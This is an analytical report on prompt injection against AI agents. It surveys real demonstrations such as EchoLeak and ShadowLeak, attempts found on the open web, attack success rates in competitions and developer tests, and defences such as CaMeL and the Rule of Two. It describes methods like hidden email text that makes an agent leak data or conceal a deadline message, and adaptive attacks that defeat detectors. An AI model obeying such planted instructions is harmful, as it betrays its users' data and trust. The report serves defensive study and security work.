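Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production system. The product was real, but only researchers carried out the attack. Even as a demonstration against a real product, it is doubtful that EchoLeak was the first, because Willison lists similar ones against ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and other products, going back to April 2023. EchoLeak is more clearly new in that it needed no click and got past several safeguards in a widely used office product.

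A related demonstration, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages, add them to a web address, and visit that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might have had no trace of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There are no known victims in this case either.

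### Attempts on the open web

To find out whether real attackers use these methods, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had the Gemini model classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were articles about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, requests for AI summaries to add context, attempts to promote a business, and traps to waste the time of unwelcome agents. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files.

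The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count, so the absolute increase is unknown. Most of the attempts were crude, apparently made by individual site owners running experiments or playing jokes. Google found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

That is fairly good evidence about the pages Google searched, but a search for familiar phrases tends to find unsophisticated attacks. The archive also leaves out most social media, and it contains no private email, which is how EchoLeak would have arrived.

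In March 2026, Unit 42 published results based on detections from its own security products. It described 12 cases and 22 techniques for writing or concealing the text. The most common aims were making an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content checks (9.5%). One site tried to make agents delete a database, and another tried to sign users up for a paid plan. The page with 24 attempts advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and tried to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advert. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed advert checker.

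Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique, while Google describes limited sophistication and growing interest. Their observations differ less than these descriptions suggest. Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker intended, so a hidden instruction to delete an agent's database counts as critical whether or not any agent would obey it. Google found similar instructions and judged them unlikely to succeed. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, also sells products that detect planted text, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. Neither study measured how many agents read the pages and followed the instructions.

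Some text addressed to agents is well meant. Unit 42's article opens with a notice telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. A scanner that searched only for instructions to AI systems might flag this notice along with the attacks.

Later cases look more like organised fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first raised their pages' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. They did not have to break into a trusted site or know who would be searching.

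Alibaba Cloud has also used this technique. In December 2026 it said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, which it had done as part of its measures against abuse, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). This still counts as prompt injection, despite the defensive motive, if the agents' users had not agreed to hand over such data. The prompts alone do not show that any agent supplied the data.

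### What OWASP found about coding agents

Coding agents have unusually broad permissions. They read material from many sources, change files and run commands on a programmer's machine, which may also store passwords for other systems. Help Net Security reports that 28 of the 53 agent projects tracked in OWASP's June 2026 report were coding agents, and that OWASP linked prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk.

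The report also counts security advisories, which are public notices of flaws. The five projects with the most were n8n (57), Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11). These figures only partly support Help Net Security's description of coding agents as the "epicenter" of the problem. Claude Code and Roo-Code, the two dedicated coding agents on the list, account for 33 of the five projects' 118 advisories, while n8n, a workflow automation platform, has more than both combined. Advisory counts do not measure attacks, and a high count can also reflect closer inspection or more open reporting.

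Individual flaws show more about how permissions fail. The coding tool Cursor let users approve certain commands in advance, so that the agent could run them without asking. Researchers showed that an attacker could alter the agent's environment so that an approved command did something harmful, and the user would not be asked to confirm it. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent's own output could change the limits of the sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain the agent.

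In the most serious event in Help Net Security's account, an automated attack program stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a component that many agent systems use, and released two versions with a hidden back door in March 2026. The program got in through badly configured software at another company, not through prompt injection. Programmers downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in the three hours before its removal. The attack affected real users, but the download count does not equal the number of victims, since one organisation may download a package many times.

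Another OWASP review, covering the first quarter of 2026, supports the emphasis on permissions. SC Media reports that it attributed many of the risks more to misconfiguration, excessive permissions and design flaws than to traditional software bugs. The *AI Security Incident Tracker*, maintained by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists a September 2026 flaw that let attackers replace trusted plugins for several coding agents with malicious code. The entry describes what attackers could have done on programmers' machines and does not record what they took.

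### Confirmed losses

Well-documented losses from hijacked agents are much rarer than demonstrations and attempts. The closest case is in *IOA State of AI H2 2026* (2026), where the security consultancy IOActive, citing a press report, says that attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot. IOActive treats this as a failure of least privilege. The case fits Hardy's definition well, whether or not the attack counts as prompt injection, because the bot could act on accounts that the attackers had no right to control.

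In two large thefts reported in September 2026, attackers used AI agents as tools rather than hijacking a victim's agent. Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first personal data breach carried out with an AI agent (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*). Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records*, describes one operator who used agents to automate more than 100 attacks, break into 27 organisations and steal over 600,000 card records. These cases are evidence that agents can steal data effectively, but they provide little evidence of how often an outsider takes control of a company's own assistant.

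In August 2026, OWASP's specialists nevertheless ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models, for the third year in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* contrasts this ranking with the low number of recorded cases. The ranking is a judgement about what could happen, and the demonstrations give it a reasonable basis.

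The low number may partly reflect poor detection. In EchoLeak, the planted text kept its source out of the answer, and in ShadowLeak, the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers. A company attacked in either way might never have known it had anything to report. But poor detection cannot explain why Google found so few advanced attacks on public pages, where anyone can look. The evidence suggests that mass attacks through the web were still immature in early 2026, but it doesn't show how often attackers send a carefully written email to one company's assistant.

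## How often prompt injection succeeds in tests

An attack success rate is either the share of attack attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose the furniture maker hires a tester, who picks 20 of its assistant's tasks, such as answering a supplier or checking an invoice, and writes ten hostile emails for each. Eight of the 200 emails work, all in the same two tasks. The attack success rate is then 4% by attempt and 10% by scenario. The rate by attempt is a better guide to how many crude emails will get through, while the rate by scenario better shows how much of the assistant's work a patient attacker could exploit.

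More tries can only raise the rate by scenario, since one success is enough for a scenario to count. The rate also depends on what the attacker can see. A tester who can watch the assistant work can see why an email failed and rewrite it, but the timber merchant would notice only that no price list arrived. Results can also depend on whether the test includes the filters a company may run around the model.

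Published results for a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, range from 0.5% to 63% depending on these choices. The first three rows below come from a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The last three come from Anthropic's system card for the model, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran the competition and supplied the benchmark, a standard set of test attacks.

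| What the figure measures | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of all attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Competition scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35.1% (13 of 37) |
| Successes when testers reran attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one try | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within ten tries | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 100 tries | 63% |

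### The 2026 competition

The competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. Participants hijacked every model. The rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Four of the scenarios belonged to a trial round, which the rates for each model leave out.)

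In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of the material an agent would read, such as part of an email, a file or a web page, and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes the text of a marketing email to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

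Dziemian and colleagues also required the attack to stay hidden, because users tend to read an agent's final reply and not the long log of its actions. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored whether the reply gave the attack away. Seven scenarios used only the check on the action.

This requirement lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24% of the attempts that led to the harmful action passed this check. A company that loses its order database is harmed whether or not the agent admits deleting it, so the relevant rate for that company is how often the agent takes the harmful action. That rate is about twice the published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about four times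 for Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A real attacker would have to discover or guess these details. Gray Swan also asked developers to turn off any filters they normally run around their models. Most of the models ran with "thinking" off, meaning they did not write out their reasoning before acting, and this may have made them easier to hijack. When the researchers later reran successful attacks on the model Kimi K2, 30% worked with thinking on and 35% with it off.

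These are good reasons to expect a stranger's email to succeed less often than a participant's. But a skilled attacker could still exceed 0.5% or 8.5% under the same conditions, because those percentages average over novices and experts, and a small number of participants produced a large share of the successes. The percentages also include every failed draft. Participants could try an attack, look at the result and submit it for a verdict only if it seemed promising. They made 67,634 submissions, and 12.8% passed.

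The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants saw the models under random names, and most models faced a similar number of attackers. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

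Success rates also varied by type of agent. Attackers succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that call tools, such as the office assistant, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. The coding scenarios may have been harder to attack because they used transcripts from real coding tools, which probably resemble the material in the models' safety training.

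Many attacks worked on more than one model. The researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. With only small changes, one template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who has beaten a resistant model therefore has a good chance against an unfamiliar one and may not need to find out which model a company uses.

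### The 2025 forerunner

Gray Swan had run a larger competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Over 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper gives an average attack success rate of 12.7%, apparently because it divides the successes by user sessions instead of attempts.

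That competition also included direct attacks, many of them closer to jailbreaking. These succeeded 5.7% of the time, while indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' emails. It is much higher than any rate in the 2026 competition, but this is poor evidence that models improved, because the scenarios, rules and counting method all changed.

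Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one try per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, they succeeded in nearly all scenarios on most models.

### Why repeated tries matter

The benchmark figures for Claude Opus 4.5 allow a closer look at persistence. A single try succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every try had the same chance and did not depend on the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries would be

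1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*

The formula gives about 38% for ten tries and 99% for 100. The published figures are 33.6% and 63%, so the formula's estimate for 100 tries is far too high.

That calculation is wrong because it treats all scenarios as equally hard. Suppose instead that 63% of the scenarios are easy, with each try succeeding 7.5% of the time, and that no try succeeds in the other 37%. The average success rate for a single try is still 4.7%, because 0.63 × 0.075 is about 0.047. Within ten tries, the attacker succeeds in 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10) of the scenarios, or about 34%. Within 100 tries, the attacker succeeds in almost all of the easy scenarios, which are about 63% of the total.

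This simple split matches all three published figures to within about half a percentage point. Other splits would fit too, and an attack might still succeed in some of the resistant scenarios on the thousandth try. But the shortfall does mean that where early tries fail, later ones are more likely to fail too.

The average of 4.7% therefore describes few of the tasks a company's agent performs. Ten hostile emails have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once if the task resembles the easy scenarios in this example, while 100 may achieve nothing if it resembles the resistant ones. A company that tests its own assistant would learn more from a list of the tasks where attacks succeeded than from the overall percentage, because it could then remove permissions or require a person's approval for those tasks.

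Results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, vary even more. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer screen with thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been almost 100%. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate from 78.6% to 57.1%. These rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number used in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If Opus 4.6 was also tested on 14 scenarios, attacks failed in three of them even after 200 attempts without safeguards, and each scenario changed the result by about seven percentage points.

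### Figures from the developers

Gray Swan updates its benchmark with attacks from new competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports results for 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, uses a larger version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. For both versions, Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of tries. A dash means that the card's text gives no figure for that combination.

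| Model | July, 1 try | July, 15 tries | September, 1 try | September, 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 9.2% |

The two columns for 15 tries come from different tests, so they don't show how a model changed over time. In July, Opus 5 was a clear improvement on Opus 4.8, but its 15-try figure rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. The September test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. It was also the first to include the effect of filters that look for dangerous requests about biology or computer security and pass them to an older model.

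Because of the filters, a figure published under one model's name may mostly reflect another model's results. In a separate test on coding tasks, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. However, Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% figure is still useful to customers, who would get the same mixture of models, but it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5.1 itself resists attacks.

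Errors in test settings can matter just as much. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking. On computer-use tasks, Opus 5's reported rate without thinking was 0.39% in the July card and 3.57% in the September card, which used the correct setting.

Anthropic has since released two more models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reports. The card also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. The card for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, also has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list of Mowshowitz's commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

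The evidence for comparing developers is weaker. In early 2026, VentureBeat reported that only Anthropic published such numbers, broken down by type of task, number of tries and safeguards. The figures above for other developers' models come from Gray Swan's tests, but Anthropic, a competitor, published them. The test conditions also differed, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection and the others through their public services, which may have had such protections. That difference could only have helped the other developers, so it does not explain Anthropic's lead.

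Models targeted in a competition tend to do worse on a benchmark built from it, because participants tailored their attacks to those models. This could also have made other developers' models look worse. For this reason Anthropic cautions against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest in the July results, and in September it reported only models that had not been competition targets. Even then, most of the other developers' models had attack success rates between 24% and 53% within 15 tries. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Claude models were the most resistant to these attacks in mid-2026. These figures do not apply to the newer models OpenAI and Google have since released.

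### What a score near zero means

Opus 5's most striking result came from a test of browser agents. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, with and without "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines a detector that looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The figures below are for models with thinking on.

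| Model | Safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Auto mode | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards account for much of the zero result, though The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented it as a possible solution to the problem. With auto mode on, the much weaker Opus 4.8 came within one scenario of the same result. The company's product never runs with all its safeguards off, so the lower figures are closer to what a customer would experience.

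A result of zero also leaves some room for statistical error. If 2.3% of all scenarios of this kind were breakable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no breakable ones about one time in twenty. The 1,290 attempts would justify a much tighter limit, about 0.23% of attempts, only if they were independent, and attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

The larger uncertainty is about attacks that were not in the test. In September Anthropic used a version with 110 browser scenarios. It had developed the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. Again no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. This is good evidence that the combination stops the kind of attack that still worked on the unprotected model, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who studies auto mode and designs a new attack to get past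 it, as researchers have done with several published defences.

Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting the benchmark from the 2025 competition because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. In both 2026 cards, it warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". It supplements them with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trains Shade on earlier Claude models, then runs it against new ones without further training.

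In July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios, with thinking on and no safeguards. For the September card, Gray Swan built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, with at least one success in each of the 40 scenarios. The July figures did not include the filters that pass requests to an older model, which explains part of the increase, but Anthropic confirms that the new version also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and all of those successes came through the older model.

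Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test rather than a forecast. The attacker trains on the same 40 scenarios it later attacks and gets 200 attempts at each. An outsider would not know the assistant's exact set-up, and could hardly send the furniture maker 200 hostile emails about the same invoice without someone noticing. The result still shows that the low July figure depended heavily on the quality of the attacker. Turning on Anthropic's detector for planted instructions cut the stronger version's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, but Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

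## Whether prompt injection can be prevented

Pessimists about prompt injection expect determined attackers to get past every new defence, as Shade got past Anthropic's detector. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A language model cannot verify who wrote the text in its context window.
2. A useful agent must act on text that outsiders wrote.
3. Attackers adapt when a defence blocks them.
4. Therefore, no defence inside the model can guarantee that an outsider will not hijack the agent.

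The conclusion does not rule out preventing prompt injection with defences outside the model. An agent with no guarantee against prompt injection may also still be safe enough for some jobs.

The model cannot tell who wrote the text it reads, but other parts of the system can. For example, a mail server can check a digital signature to confirm that an email came from a timber merchant. The system must still limit what each sender can request, because the merchant is allowed to ask when the company will pay its invoice but not what a rival charges.

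An assistant can act on an email by taking a fact from it, such as an invoice number, or by choosing which tools to use next based on what it says. Answering a supplier usually requires only the fact, so ordinary code can keep the email from changing the sequence of steps. Opening an account by following instructions on a supplier's web page is harder to protect, because the assistant has to take the steps from the page.

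Few people dispute that attackers adapt, but some argue that real attackers have limited time and money and seldom see how an agent reacted to their text, and that defenders adapt too. How much these factors reduce the risk depends on how well defences work against an attacker who does study them.

### Training, prompting and screening

Developers can train a model on examples of planted instructions and reward it for ignoring them. They can also arrange the prompt so that the user's request stands out, or have a separate classifier screen outside text before the agent reads it. All three methods leave the decision to a model that has learned from examples.

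Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but had tested them against fixed lists of known attacks or automated attackers built without the defence in mind. Nasr and colleagues used automated attackers that revised each attempt based on the last result, and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They did not tightly limit computing power because they wanted to know whether attackers could break a defence at all, rather than how little computing power they would need.

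| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt according to its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt that a program has optimised | 96% to 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep to the user's task | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
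| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist harmful requests | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from a dummy task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

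RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaking. The other defences target prompt injection, and several did far worse against the adaptive attacks than in earlier tests. The Meta SecAlign paper had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The adaptive attacks raised it to 96%.

These percentages do not predict how often an attack emailed by a stranger will succeed. The automated attacker saw each detector's confidence score, for example, which an outsider writing to the furniture maker would not. The rows also cannot be compared with each other, because each defence faced a different test. But the results are strong evidence that the original figures were near zero because the attacks were weak. In a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants,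 taken together, succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues cite research on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed against new ones. Only training that generated new attacks throughout produced real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it used. OpenAI and Anthropic now train their agents in a broadly similar way, but Nasr and colleagues did not test those programmes.

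Training can have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with its Meta SecAlign version, which was trained to resist prompt injection. In the paired-email experiment, the original model replied without permission about half the time, and the trained version did so more than 85% of the time. In another test, both models refused to obey 4,300 planted instructions, but the original reported 89.8% of them as suspicious and the trained version only 54.6%. A single model is weak evidence about training in general, but these results show that a model can get better at ignoring familiar attacks while getting worse at judging what its user wants.

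The main drawback of detectors is false alarms. Many of the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study read like routine business notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block genuine mail. Detectors still stop cruder attacks. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, better detectors and a better response to their warnings cut the success rate of attacks on one model from 7.6% to 1.4%.

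### How CaMeL fixes the plan first

In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model would plan and use tools but never read outside text. A quarantined model without tools would read that text. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team published CaMeL, which builds on this idea (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

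Suppose the clerk asks the office assistant to tell the timber merchant when the company will pay the invoice mentioned in its latest email. With CaMeL, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the invoice number, looks up the payment date and sends that date to the merchant.
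2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and stores it. The privileged model never sees the contents.
3. The program hands the email to the quarantined model, which must return an invoice number and nothing else.
4. The interpreter looks up the date. It also records that the number came from an outsider's email and that the date depends on that number.
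5. Before the send tool runs, the interpreter checks the company's policy. The policy might allow payment details to go only to the supplier named on the invoice.

If the email contains an instruction to attach a rival's price list, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that reads prices and the model that reads the email cannot add one. The program may contain branches, such as one reply for an approved invoice and another for a disputed one. The email can influence which branch runs, but it cannot create a new one.

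The email could still give the number of a rival's invoice. The plan would then run as written and send the merchant the rival's payment date, unless the policy check stopped it. The CaMeL paper describes this kind of weakness in Willison's original proposal, using an example in which text planted in meeting notes changes an email address, so a document goes to the wrong person. CaMeL adds the labels and policies in the last two steps to address it.

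CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as eliminating nearly all of the benchmark's attacks with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports a later test of an adapted version of CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the adapted version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

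Differences in set-up may explain part of this disagreement. CaMeL writes the code that handles a tool's output before it sees any output, so it needs a description of the output's format. AgentDojo does not provide these descriptions by default, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) had to add them to get reasonable performance.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in the AgentDojo benchmark among several agents and tested five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent ran it. The attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL all passed through messages between agents. One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so AgentDojo can no longer show how much protection CaMeL adds to the best models. The researchers warn that this result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since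 people have hijacked every leading model in larger competitions. The case for CaMeL rests more on its design, which prevents an email from adding steps to the plan, however persuasive the email is.

That protection reduces performance, though less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. CaMeL also makes the model process more text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task.

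Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no security policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A company that leaves the checks off to preserve performance still has a fixed plan but no protection against a swapped invoice number.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which attaches a label such as "secret" or "untrusted" to each piece of data, copies the label to anything computed from that data, and stops labelled data from reaching certain tools. Garby and colleagues show that information-flow control is easy to get wrong. CaMeL labels a variable when the program changes it, but an unchanged variable can also reveal a secret. For example, if a program clears a warning for any customer with a high balance, a warning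 that remains shows that the balance is low. CaMeL also retries a program after a failure, and each retry can leak a little more about the secret that caused the failure.

FIDES, another system of this kind, has an option to relax its rules to stay useful. It can let through values with few possible options, such as yes or no, because each can carry only a little information. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer then can't tell a harmless exception from a real leak.

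Their alternative is a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that its labels follow the data. An agent written in it resisted prompt injection in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. The proof covers how labels spread, but it can't guarantee that a company has labelled its data correctly or written sensible policies.

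Token use depends heavily on the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer screen, and reported token overheads of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version. The FIDES version called its planner at every step, with the full history each time.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three further gaps in CaMeL, which trusts the user's initial request, does not prevent manipulated output, and can leak data through side channels. In the accounts department, for example, if the clerk pastes part of an email into a request, the privileged model will treat it as the clerk's own words. If the clerk asks for a summary, a planted email can still make it false.

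### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A company can also assume that some attacks will succeed and restrict the agent accordingly. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) introduces a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. The paper's patterns constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". For example, the furniture maker could let its assistant choose only among six standard replies. A hijacked assistant might then send the wrong reply, but it could not send a price list. The restriction would also prevent the assistant from answering supplier questions that none of the six replies covered.

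Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a simpler limit. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised. The office assistant has all three, so the company would have to remove one or supervise the assistant.

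| Property to remove | What the company could do | What this costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Let the assistant read mail only from known suppliers | The timber merchant is a known supplier |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Take away its access to company records | It can no longer look up payment dates |
| Changes and external communication | Have it write drafts for the clerk to send | The clerk must check every draft |

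The rule adapts the lethal trifecta but covers more, because it counts any change to a system, not only external messages. An agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete the order database would therefore need supervision. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences and as a supplement to least privilege. The rule also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, an agent might search the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

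The usual fallback is to have a person approve the agent's actions, but this depends on that person's attention. The CaMeL paper warns of "user fatigue", in which people asked for approval constantly can start agreeing to everything. Willison cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jetlagged. Meta warns that users may confirm a warning blindly, and concedes that approval does not suit agents that work in the background.

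Approval works better if it is rare and depends on an action's consequences. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing it would commit the company to a contract. The guide recommends letting routine invoices through and requiring separate approval for a new commitment. It also says that instructions to the agent are a weak defence on their own, and tells companies to test that untrusted content cannot authorise sensitive actions.

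### When an email claims approval

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even an agent that separates instructions from data well must still judge which claims to believe. Their example is a travel refund email that claims a department head's approval. An agent that believes such claims will pay anyone who makes them, but one that ignores them will reject genuine requests.

Detectors that saw only the emails had scored close to chance on such claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the agents themselves in 150 scenarios where the user had not authorised any reply, and had a model rewrite the emails after each failure. The original emails made Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message less than 1% of the time. After at most 15 rounds in each of three runs, the rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, most often by making the permission appear to come from the user. The most effective of these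 emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time.

The broader argument, which they first give informally, is that an attacker can always invent circumstances in which a forbidden action would look proper. A defender who tightens the rules to exclude those circumstances will also block people who are really in them. A short proof makes part of this precise. Suppose a genuine email and a false one give the agent exactly the same information, and let *p* be the probability that it pays the refund after reading either. It wrongly pays the false claim with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add up to 1:

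*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of them must therefore be 50% or more, however capable the agent is. More training cannot help, because the agent lacks the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

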